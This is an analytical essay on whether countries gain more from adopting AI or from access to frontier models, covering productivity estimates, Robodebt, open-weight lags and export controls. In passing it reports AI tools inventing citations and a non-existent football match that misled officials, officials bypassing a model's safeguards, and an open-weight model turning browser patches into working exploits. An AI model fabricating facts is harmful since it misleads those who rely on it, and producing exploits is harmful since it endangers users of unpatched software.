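The best-measured use of AI in benefits is an emergency cash programme in Togo. When the pandemic hit in 2020, the government wanted to send money to its poorest people but had no register of who they were. Researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of mobile phone use, and the programme paid people through their phones. The model left out 4–21% fewer of the poor than choosing recipients by where they lived would have. It made 9–35% more such errors than a full social register would have, but Togo would have needed years to build one. Speed mattered a lot, and a mistake meant that somebody missed a payment, which is less bad than a false accusation.

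AI has had mixed results in schools. In Edo State in Nigeria, the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in 2024 in which pupils practised English with Microsoft's free chatbot, guided by teachers. In a randomised comparison, their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional teaching. In a Turkish high school, students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly, but then did 17% worse than their classmates in an exam without it. A version that gave hints written by teachers largely avoided this harm.

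### Robodebt

The Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, commonly known as Robodebt, used no machine learning. It is still a useful warning because it went wrong by taking a person out of the process, the kind of change that makes automation worthwhile.

Australian welfare benefits depend on a claimant's income each fortnight, but the tax office records only annual income. For a long time, when the welfare agency's records didn't match the tax office's, an official would investigate by checking with the employer. From 2016 an online system replaced most of that work. It asked claimants to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't, it divided their annual income evenly over the year.

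Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The system averaged the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, recorded her as earning A$1,000 in each, even those when she had no income, and issued a demand for repayment.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this was not consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't make this clear. The agency's caseload rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Within months claimants, journalists and front-line staff were pointing out the error, and in 2017 members of an appeals tribunal found that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the practice until November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case brought by claimant Deanna Amato.

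In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A class action brought a further A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told it that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

The agency expanded the scheme before checking it, although comparing a thousand automated debts with real payslips would have exposed the fault in a few weeks. Because the scheme handled 20,000 cases a week, each month that the agency denied the fault harmed tens of thousands more people. The delay in stopping did at least as much harm as the early expansion, and the agency might have avoided most of the harm if it had decided in advance what would make it stop.

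### Invented sources

Generative AI has since caused a smaller failure in the same part of the Australian government. The employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case. After a university researcher noticed the errors, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and refunded its final payment. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed.

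In Britain a similar error had more serious consequences. In October 2025 officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, relying on an assessment by West Midlands Police. The assessment was based partly on trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told MPs that the force hadn't used AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying that the invented match came from Copilot, and he retired within days. The assessment had several other faults, so the ban can't be blamed on Copilot alone.

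In both cases, neither of which involved a rushed national programme, someone saved a little time on research and nobody used that time to check the result. The Copilot trials had already found this problem. At Business and Trade, 22% of the diarists had noticed false information that the tool presented as fact, and some users at Work and Pensions found that checking its output cancelled the time saved. Staff who skip the checks will report larger savings than staff who do them, so a department that judges its tools by minutes saved will tend to reward staff for not checking.

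## How much would faster adoption add to national output?

A few minutes saved per official are hard to find even in one ministry's budget, so economists who want a figure for a whole country mostly calculate it. Much of the argument between them comes down to one short sum and the numbers they put into it:

$$\text{gain in total factor productivity} \approx E \times U \times S$$

- $E$ is exposure, the share of the economy's output that comes from tasks AI could do.
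- $U$ is use, the share of those tasks where organisations actually use AI.
- $S$ is the average saving in total cost on the tasks where they use it.

If paperwork makes up 10% of an economy, organisations use AI for half of it, and AI cuts the cost of that half by 20%, productivity rises by about 1%.

The calculation relies on a result the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy, a small fall in the cost of one task raises national productivity by that fall times the task's share of output. Economists can ignore the extra gain from workers moving to other jobs, because the last person hired adds about as much value in one place as in another. The result holds only for small changes, so it can't account for new industries or faster scientific discovery.

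### Acemoglu's 0.66%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains where his inputs come from. Tasks that AI can do account for 19.9% of the American wage bill. In 23% of those tasks, AI is cheaper than the workers it would replace or help. Experiments suggest that it cuts labour costs by 27%, and because labour is a little over half of all costs, total costs fall by about 14.4%.

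$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu treats it as a ceiling because the experiments covered work that is easy for AI to learn, such as drafting text, while some exposed tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, are harder. When he assumes smaller savings on the hard tasks, he gets 0.53% over ten years.

Output per worker should rise by more than this, because firms that become more productive also invest more. If investment keeps pace with output, dividing the same figure by labour's share gives a rise of about 1.2% over the decade.

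The table changes his inputs one at a time. The "better models" rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Change | Exposure | Use | Saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice the use | 19.9% | 46% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Twice the saving | 19.9% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Every exposed task uses AI | 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Better models, same use | 30% | 23% | 20% | 1.4% |
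| Better models, twice the use | 30% | 46% | 20% | 2.8% |

Doubling use and doubling the saving have the same effect on output, so the calculation alone gives no reason to prefer adoption to research. Better models raise exposure and the saving, but most obstacles to use are within organisations. Any country can rent a better model developed elsewhere, but it has to reorganise its own benefits offices.

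Adoption is also worth more as models improve, because the inputs are multiplied together. Doubling use adds 0.66 points with Acemoglu's figures and about 1.4 with the better models. But use can't go above 100%, so a country that already used today's AI for every task the AI could do would depend entirely on better models for further gains of this kind.

### Higher estimates

Misch and colleagues, economists at the International Monetary Fund, applied Acemoglu's method to 31 European countries and estimated a gain of about 1.1% over five years. They compare this with 0.71%, the figure in an earlier draft of his paper. With his inputs and Europe's mix of industries, the gain is just under 0.8%, because slightly more of Europe's work is exposed to AI. They then lowered the assumed rate of use from 23% to 18%, because lower wages give European firms less reason to save labour. That change alone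 would cut the gain to about 0.6%. Most of the increase to 1.1% comes from a more generous measure of what AI can do. They kept Acemoglu's figure for the saving per task.

The five-year period is also a judgement, since the calculation doesn't determine how long the gain takes to arrive. Misch and colleagues chose five years because they hold AI's abilities and use constant, and they didn't expect either to stay constant for ten.

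Misch, Park and colleagues also ran 44 combinations of published assumptions, which gave Norway gains ranging from near zero to 5.1%. They cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who show that other inputs can raise Acemoglu's estimate for the United States tenfold. Their most quoted policy result is that occupational licensing, the EU's AI Act and privacy law could together reduce Europe's gain by over 30%. This assumes that the rules halve exposure to AI wherever they apply. They chose half as a middle value, so the result shows the loss if the rules have that much effect. Their *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025) keeps the 1.1% figure.

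Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) at Goldman Sachs are far more optimistic. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, they estimate that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They assume that AI could do a quarter of current work, that it fully replaces 7% of workers, and that another 63% keep their jobs and become more productive. They also assume that most of the replaced workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive.

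A boost of 1.5 points a year adds up to about 16% over a decade, roughly thirteen times the 1.2% that Acemoglu's figures imply. Exposure explains little of the gap, since 25% is not much more than 19.9%. The largest difference is in how widely AI is used. Hatzius and colleagues assume widespread adoption, and going from 23% to 100% multiplies the gain by more than four. The remaining factor of a little over two must come from a larger saving wherever AI is used. Hatzius and colleagues took the gains for workers who keep their jobs from studies in which firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI saw productivity grow 2 to 3 points a year faster. If the firms that bought AI were already improving faster, those studies overstate its effect.

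The two ten-year periods also start at different times. Acemoglu's covers the next ten years, whereas Goldman's begins when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Adoption has already reached that level according to the executive surveys, but not according to the Census Bureau, which puts it at about 20% of American firms.

Goldman's economists left the 1.5-point gain out of their baseline forecast in 2023. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts AI's contribution to US growth at 0.4 points by 2034. The table converts the estimates into a rough yearly gain in output per worker.

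| Estimate | Where | Published result | Rough gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.66% total factor productivity over ten years | 0.1 points |
| Misch and colleagues | Europe | 1.1% total factor productivity over five years | 0.4 points |
| Goldman Sachs, baseline | United States | 0.4 points of growth by 2034 | 0.4 points |
| Hatzius and colleagues | United States | 1.5 points a year once adoption is widespread | 1.5 points |

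According to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, the bank's economists were "quite sympathetic" to Acemoglu's view that automating many exposed tasks doesn't pay yet. But they objected to his leaving out the movement of workers into new kinds of work, which they consider a main source of past growth. They cite David Autor's finding that 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. I would side with Goldman over several decades and with Acemoglu over a few years, since new occupations take time to appear.

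The value of faster adoption depends on which estimate is right. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and gets its full gain from AI in ten years instead of twenty, at a steady pace in both cases. Leaving aside growth, interest and the cost of adoption, it would gain about $60 billion more in total on Acemoglu's figures and about $800 billion more on Goldman's.

### Inputs that newer models have overtaken

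The exposure estimates are the most out of date. Acemoglu's paper and the one by Misch and colleagues both start from a 2023 study of which tasks a language model could help someone do in half the time. Goldman's baseline assumes that AI can work out the interest cost of financing a building but can't analyse the cost of medical care across all American hospitals. Models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and an analysis of hospital costs is largely that kind of work. Goldman's scenario for much more powerful AI, which gives 2.9 points a year, is closer to current abilities than its baseline. Goldman also excludes jobs done mostly outdoors or by hand, which still looks sensible for now.

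The 27% saving in labour costs is probably too low as well, at least for programming, because it comes from experiments with much weaker tools than today's. People may also hand over a whole job where they once asked for help with a paragraph, so the saving on a paragraph is a poor guide to the saving on the whole job.

Acemoglu's 23% figure for use comes from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of when it would be profitable for a firm to build a computer vision system (software that interprets images). Renting a language model to read a case file costs a few cents, so that calculation is a poor guide to office work. But cheap models don't raise the figure to 100%, because the larger costs now are connecting old databases, retraining staff and settling who is responsible for mistakes. Because of these costs, 23% may turn out to be about right, though not for the reason Acemoglu gave.

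Within about three years of ChatGPT, Americans may have reached the level of AI use that Acemoglu allowed for a decade. His assumptions about exposure and use together imply that AI is used in 4.6% of work. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for 1.8 hours a week, about 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Hours spent with a chatbot are not the same as a share of tasks, but the two figures are close. If each use saved as much as he assumes, most of the 0.66% gain should already have occurred.

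### What firms have gained so far

In the survey of nearly 6,000 firms, 89% of executives said that AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while American executives expect 2.25%. The 1.4% average is nearly half a percentage point a year, close to the estimate for Europe and well above Acemoglu's.

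Half of the expected 1.4% productivity gain comes from cutting staff. The executives expect output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. A firm that makes the same amount with fewer people is more productive, but the country produces more only if the people who leave find work elsewhere. American employees, asked the same question, expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

These executives forecast their own sales and hiring well, but none of them has forecast the effect of AI before. They reported no effect from AI over the past three years and predict gains over the next three. Their firms may be on the rising part of a J-curve, or the executives may just be optimistic.

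Company accounts suggest a larger effect than the survey does. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank studied EU and American firms up to 2024 and found that AI had raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly in larger firms. If firms that use AI produced half of an economy's output, the national gain would already be about 2%, well above the 1.2% rise in output per worker that Acemoglu's figures imply for the whole decade. It seems unlikely that nine in ten executives would miss a gain this large. The method may not have fully separated the effect of AI from the fact that better-run firms adopt it first. The firms may also have been using older kinds of AI, such as software for analysing large datasets, which their executives no longer think of as AI. Castellacci, reviewing the research on firms in November 2026, describes the effects on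 productivity as positive on average but limited.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found even smaller effects in Denmark. They linked surveys of chatbot use to official data on pay and hours, and the effects on both were close to zero up to 2024. Users said they saved around 3% of their working time. Productivity could have risen without raising pay, because the gain could have gone to employers or customers, or workers could have used the saved time to work at a slower pace. But if they had used much of it for extra work, some of the gain should have reached wages after two years.

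### How a large saving becomes a small one

Suppose AI cuts the time people spend on writing by 40%, in line with the better experiments. Writing takes up a tenth of an average worker's time, so a user saves 4% of the week. Four workers in ten use AI, so the national saving is 1.6% of working time. If they spend half of that time on more work, the gain is 0.8%. Labour is about half of costs, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.4%.

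Some of what remains never becomes output. Speeding up one step doesn't help if the work then waits for something else, as the benefits office found with its payslips. Two law firms may both use AI to write better pitches for the same client, and the gain the winner reports will be the other's loss. Outside the United States, much of the subscription money goes abroad, where it counts towards another country's income.

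Some of the remaining gain goes unmeasured. If competition halves the price of a translation and the price index does not capture the fall, the national accounts will show translators producing less even though they are translating as much as before.

### American productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose with no increase in hours worked.

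Productivity growth over the full year, 2.4%, is a better guide than growth in a single quarter. A month earlier, the first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% on average since 1947. So American productivity growth has returned to about its long-run average after more than a decade below it. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the past year.

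Spending on AI is certainly adding to output. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate in the third quarter and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Overall growth for the quarter was first estimated at 3.4%, then revised to 4.3%, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Part of the money goes abroad to pay for imported chips. Building data centres adds to output whether or not anyone uses them well, so we can learn very little about adoption from this growth.

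Economists who try to separate AI's effect from other causes mostly credit it with a small part of the productivity gain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI.

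Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news service Yicai that AI may have added a total of about 0.5 points to productivity since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). Productivity has grown roughly 6 points more since then than it would have at its 2007 to 2019 rate, so AI would account for about a twelfth of the improvement. The 0.5 points is still two-fifths of the gain that Acemoglu's figures imply for ten years. Furman thinks that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot, while most have barely started and some have become less productive by hiring people to experiment. He expects annual growth of around 2.5%, rather than the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

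Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is gloomier. He told Yicai that the gains of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, and that his estimate for 2026 was negative. Output per hour could still have risen if workers had more equipment. He spoke in July, and the Federal Reserve paper rests mostly on analysis from June, so neither accounted for the strong third quarter.

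The best sign of an effect is in the information sector. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that productivity there has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the whole economy. The sector includes software companies, and programming is where AI has improved most. But it also includes companies that sell AI, and Carollo and colleagues note that model developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the growth may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that company executives increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about productivity, though they have an obvious incentive to do so.

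### Public services in the accounts

None of these American figures would change much if every federal department adopted AI. The headline productivity figure, which covers business, excludes government.

Public services count towards national output, but most have no price, so statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. By that method, a government office's output is the sum of its wages, its purchases and the wear on its buildings and equipment. Its measured productivity can hardly change, because output and inputs are nearly the same number. Britain and several other European countries measure the output of some services directly, for instance by counting operations or pupils, but they still use cost for services such as defence, where there is nothing obvious to count.

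The benefits office might cut the work on a claim from four hours to three and decide a third more claims with the same 120 caseworkers. Statisticians who count claims would then record a third more output, while those who measure output by its cost would record no increase. Neither group would record an increase if the office decided the same number of claims but cut the wait from six weeks to days, although claimants would probably value that most. If the office kept deciding 4,000 claims a month and let 30 caseworkers go, a country that measures output by cost would record a fall in national output until the 30 found other jobs.

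## When does access to the newest models matter more?

The estimates of what faster adoption would add to national output take the available models as given. But a country that concentrates on using AI relies on others to improve the models and keep selling them. The case against putting adoption first is that the models may improve too fast for that country to keep up, or that their sellers may withdraw access.

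### A country that follows the frontier

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps modelled the technology a country uses as chasing the best technology known, and argued that education speeds up the chase. A version for AI needs only two numbers. Let $F$ be the productivity of the best users of AI anywhere, which grows by a share $g$ each year. A follower country has productivity $C$, and each year it closes a fixed share $k$ of the gap:

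$$C_{\text{next year}} = C + k(F - C)$$

In time the follower grows as fast as the frontier. Its yearly gain, $k(F - C)$, then equals $gC$, so that

$$\frac{C}{F} = \frac{k}{k+g}$$

If the follower closes a fifth of the gap each year ($k = 0.2$) and the frontier grows by 2% a year, the follower settles at 91% of the frontier level. If the frontier grows by 20% a year, it settles at 50%.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Frontier grows 2% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
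|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 80% | 67% |

Everyone grows at a rate set by the frontier, but a follower that adopts faster stays closer to it. Doubling the adoption speed $k$ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the follower's level by about 5% when the frontier advances slowly and by a third when it advances quickly. A fast frontier therefore makes quick adoption more valuable, although people usually cite it as a reason to care about research instead.

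A country behind the frontier also gains when the frontier advances faster, even though it falls further behind. If the frontier starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, a country that starts at 91 reaches 100 after five years. If the frontier grows by 20% a year instead, the country reaches 138 over the same period but drops to 55% of the frontier level. It loses out only if its rank matters more than its income, as it may in war, or if it can no longer get the technology.

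No leading economy has ever raised its productivity by 20% a year. Goldman's estimate of an extra 1.5 percentage points a year, the highest of the main estimates in the previous section, would raise $g$ from 2% to 3.5% and lower the follower's level from 91% to 85%. Growth of 20% is more plausible in a single line of work, such as programming.

The model makes three convenient assumptions: the frontier grows at the same rate however far ahead the leader is, $k$ doesn't depend on how good the AI models are, and followers can always get the technology. Most of the case for frontier access rests on doubts about one of these.

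### Research that speeds itself up

If AI speeds up AI research, the laboratory with the best model will also improve fastest, and a lead of a few months could grow into one of years. The best evidence that this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

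METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

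The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts sharply in response. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will be able in 2027 to replace all its human researchers with AI and get better results than it would with only the best humans. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a government that spends 2027 connecting today's models to its case files may be doing work that the next models would do for it.

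Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts wrongly treat benchmark results as a measure of how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he takes the length of task that METR's tests imply AI should be able to finish 80% of the time and compares it with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The implied length is 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. He uses little data from Anthropic, so he can't rule out that it is well ahead of both.

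METR's own update in November also found that models did much better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Choosing what to research next takes similar judgement. However, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

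Even if research speeds itself up, the followers' lag grows only if the leader's gains stay inside the leading laboratory. So far those gains have spread quickly. But when progress accelerates, the gap in capability widens even if the lag in months stays constant, because three months at double speed bring as much progress as six months did before. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, which would limit the lead but would be worrying in itself.

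The argument also gives most countries no reason to build a frontier model. A country that starts a laboratory now, several years behind, won't gain a compounding lead. It needs the right to use whatever the leaders produce.

### Work that only a better model can do

A small difference in reliability can decide whether a task is possible. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step jobs by itself, needs 20 steps to settle a benefit claim. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes without an error in 36% of cases. At 99%, it does so in 82%. An office could build a service around the second agent but probably not the first, even though their benchmark scores might differ by only four points.

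The newsletter Interconnects argues that open-weight models are always catching up, because the best closed models, which companies rent out but don't publish, keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks. Once an open-weight model can do a task, though, the cost of that task falls enormously. A country that waits for open-weight models therefore gets each new ability later but pays much less for it.

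Early access to the newest models matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A drug company that finds a molecule three months before its rival may get the patent, leaving the rival with nothing. A benefits office that automates a step three months late loses three months of savings on that step. Challapally and colleagues report that large firms take nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. At that pace, a firm that starts a pilot with the newest closed model might well have an open-weight model of the same ability by the time it reaches full use.

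Better models may also make adoption easier, as the British trial of AI on old government code suggests. If models did more of the work of connecting systems and cleaning data, $k$ would rise as frontier models improved.

Any country that can use those models would benefit, wherever their developers are. But the models would do only part of the work, since deciding who is responsible for a wrong decision, or which of three addresses to trust, is closer to the judgement tasks that METR found models do poorly. For an individual office, the prospect of better models is mainly a reason to delay the parts of a project that next year's model will do more cheaply and start the rest now.

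### When a supplier or its government says no

Followers can lose access to the newest models within days of their release, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered a halt to foreign access days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) says the order covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic withdrew both models. The company believed that officials had acted after finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

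Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times. On the same day OpenAI gave a new model only a limited release (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to about 200 organisations it chose. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of them, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access throughout, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off. The quality of Europe's adoption policy and its willingness to pay made no difference.

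The episode did less damage to ordinary services than it might seem, because services such as pension systems do not run on four-day-old models, and a ministry using an older model could carry on. A long or wide cut-off that covers models already in use is a greater danger, and the June order shows that a government can impose one within days.

Open-weight models are the main protection, because nobody can take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. They also limit what suppliers can charge. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is a quarter of the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so the case file that costs twelve cents to read and summarise with Fable costs three cents with Kimi.

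Switching models seems fairly easy, at least for people who use a chatbot in a browser. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, RAND counted visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries and found that the share going to Chinese chatbots rose by ten points to 13% within two months of the launch of DeepSeek's R1, then settled at around 6%. An organisation that has connected a model to its records has more to do, since it must test the replacement on old cases. But the databases and redesigned procedures, which cost the most, work with either model.

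This protection depends on developers continuing to publish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights. That was probably wise, but it shows that followers get what a company decides to release. A developer could also stop publishing weights once it has a model worth charging more for, and Beijing could restrict exports as Washington did.

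### Distillation

Open-weight developers may stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, in which a laboratory sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers independently. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models in this way.

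OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their models' outputs, but their legal position is weak. American copyright protects works by human authors, so a company can't easily claim to own its model's answers. Its main claim would be for breach of contract, which is hard to enforce against a laboratory in China. The companies can instead look for suspicious accounts and block them.

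Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. If a company keeps its strongest system to itself, followers can neither use it nor learn from it, and their lag could grow quickly. Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, writes in Asia Times that distillation can close gaps but cannot by itself produce the next big advance. If every developer relied on following others, there would be no new advances to adopt.

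### Computing power for use

A published model is useful only to someone who can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even if engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, the model fills 1.5 terabytes, so one copy needs at least eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. That hardware is within a large ministry's budget but not a town council's.

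Agents need far more computing than chatbots because they reread their material at every step. Suppose an agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 to settle one benefit claim. At the prices above, handling the imaginary office's 4,000 monthly claims would cost $48,000 with Fable 5.2 and $12,000 with Kimi. Both amounts are small compared with the pay of 120 caseworkers, so price alone wouldn't stop the office from using either model.

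A shortage of computing capacity might stop the country, though. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a World Bank finding that high-income countries hold 77% of the world's capacity in shared data centres, where many companies rent space. Lower-middle-income countries hold 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. India has skilled people, plenty of data and a good public system for digital identity and payments, but it has very few data centres for its size and its electricity network needs heavy investment. It could rent computing abroad, but that would bring back the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove.

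Much routine work doesn't need the newest models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, and that this demand will fund smaller, specialised ones. A country short of chips could sort forms with small models and rent a large one for hard cases. But the computing power needed to run models still limits adoption, and a government that counts only licences and training courses will miss this.

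### Where being first matters most

The case for access to the newest models is strongest in security, because security depends on having an advantage over others. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview after the model found thousands of weaknesses in software. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) warns that such abilities could widen the gap between countries "overnight" and expose banks, power grids and hospitals to attack. An organisation with early access can find and repair its own weak points, while one without it risks an enemy finding them first. A three-month delay could be disastrous for a power grid, though it would matter little to a benefits office.

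Using models behind the frontier does not protect an organization, because attackers can use them too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The model worked out the flaws from the repaired code, which the developers had already published.

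That case also shows the limits of early access, because the repairs already existed and users were still exposed until they installed them. A hospital that takes four months to update its computers gains little from knowing about a weakness three months early. Defence needs both the newest models and an organisation quick enough to act on what they find. Ding, whose theory concerns long-run growth, accepts that being first may matter more for military power.

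### How far behind are the followers?

According to Raschka, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed model on 3 December 2026, meaning that a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows each day until the next open release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

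These figures probably understate the followers' lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably give a better estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score internally long before they sell the model.

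The follower model can convert these lags into losses. If a country always uses AI models $d$ years old, its level falls to $\frac{k}{k+g}(1+g)^{-d}$ of the frontier. With the frontier growing at 20% a year, using models three months old lowers the country's level by about 4%, and using models nine months old lowers it by about 13%. Slow use, with $k$ at 0.2, halves it. Even in the fast world, delays inside organisations do several times more harm than delays in getting the model, unless an important task is just beyond what the older model can do.

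Access to the newest models doesn't by itself lead to wide use. US companies build the leading models, yet the country ranked only 21st in Microsoft's index of AI use in early 2026, though the index may undercount Americans. The Council on Foreign Relations calls deployment "fairly independent of development".

### Evidence that would settle it

Followers can catch up cheaply if they stay less than a year behind on private tests, companies sell their best models soon after building them, and someone keeps publishing model weights. All three conditions seem to hold for ordinary office work at the end of 2026, but they already fail for the strongest cyber models.

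The most informative measurement would be how long companies use a model internally before releasing it. If that grew from months to a year or more while AI did more of the research, published comparisons would keep showing a small lag behind the best public models, even though those models would be well behind the ones companies used internally. METR's redacted report suggests that outsiders will struggle to get this data.

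Economists could test the economic claim more directly by comparing the productivity of the American companies that regained Mythos 5 in June with that of similar companies that had to wait. If the first group pulled ahead in output, and not only in security, and stayed ahead after the others got access, a lead of a few weeks would matter more than the follower model implies. Comparing firms that use closed models with firms that use open ones would be easier but less reliable, because ambitious firms may buy the best of everything.

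### Three kinds of country

The United States hardly needs public money to stay at the frontier. Yang reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are on course to invest roughly $650 billion in AI in 2026, so another billion from the government would add about 0.15%. The same billion would do much more in federal offices that still run programs from the 1960s. The exception is security, where the government has reason to pay for early access to the newest models and for tests of what they can do, regardless of the effect on productivity.

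China can't rely on renting models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither company offers its services there. It needs its own laboratories close to the frontier, and it has them. Its harder problem is chips, which it needs both to train models and to run them for a billion people. Domestic makers supplied about 41% of its AI chips in 2025, according to Yang. If Ding is right that diffusion is weak in China, the country should put additional money into getting AI used, but that advice depends on the laboratories it has already paid for.

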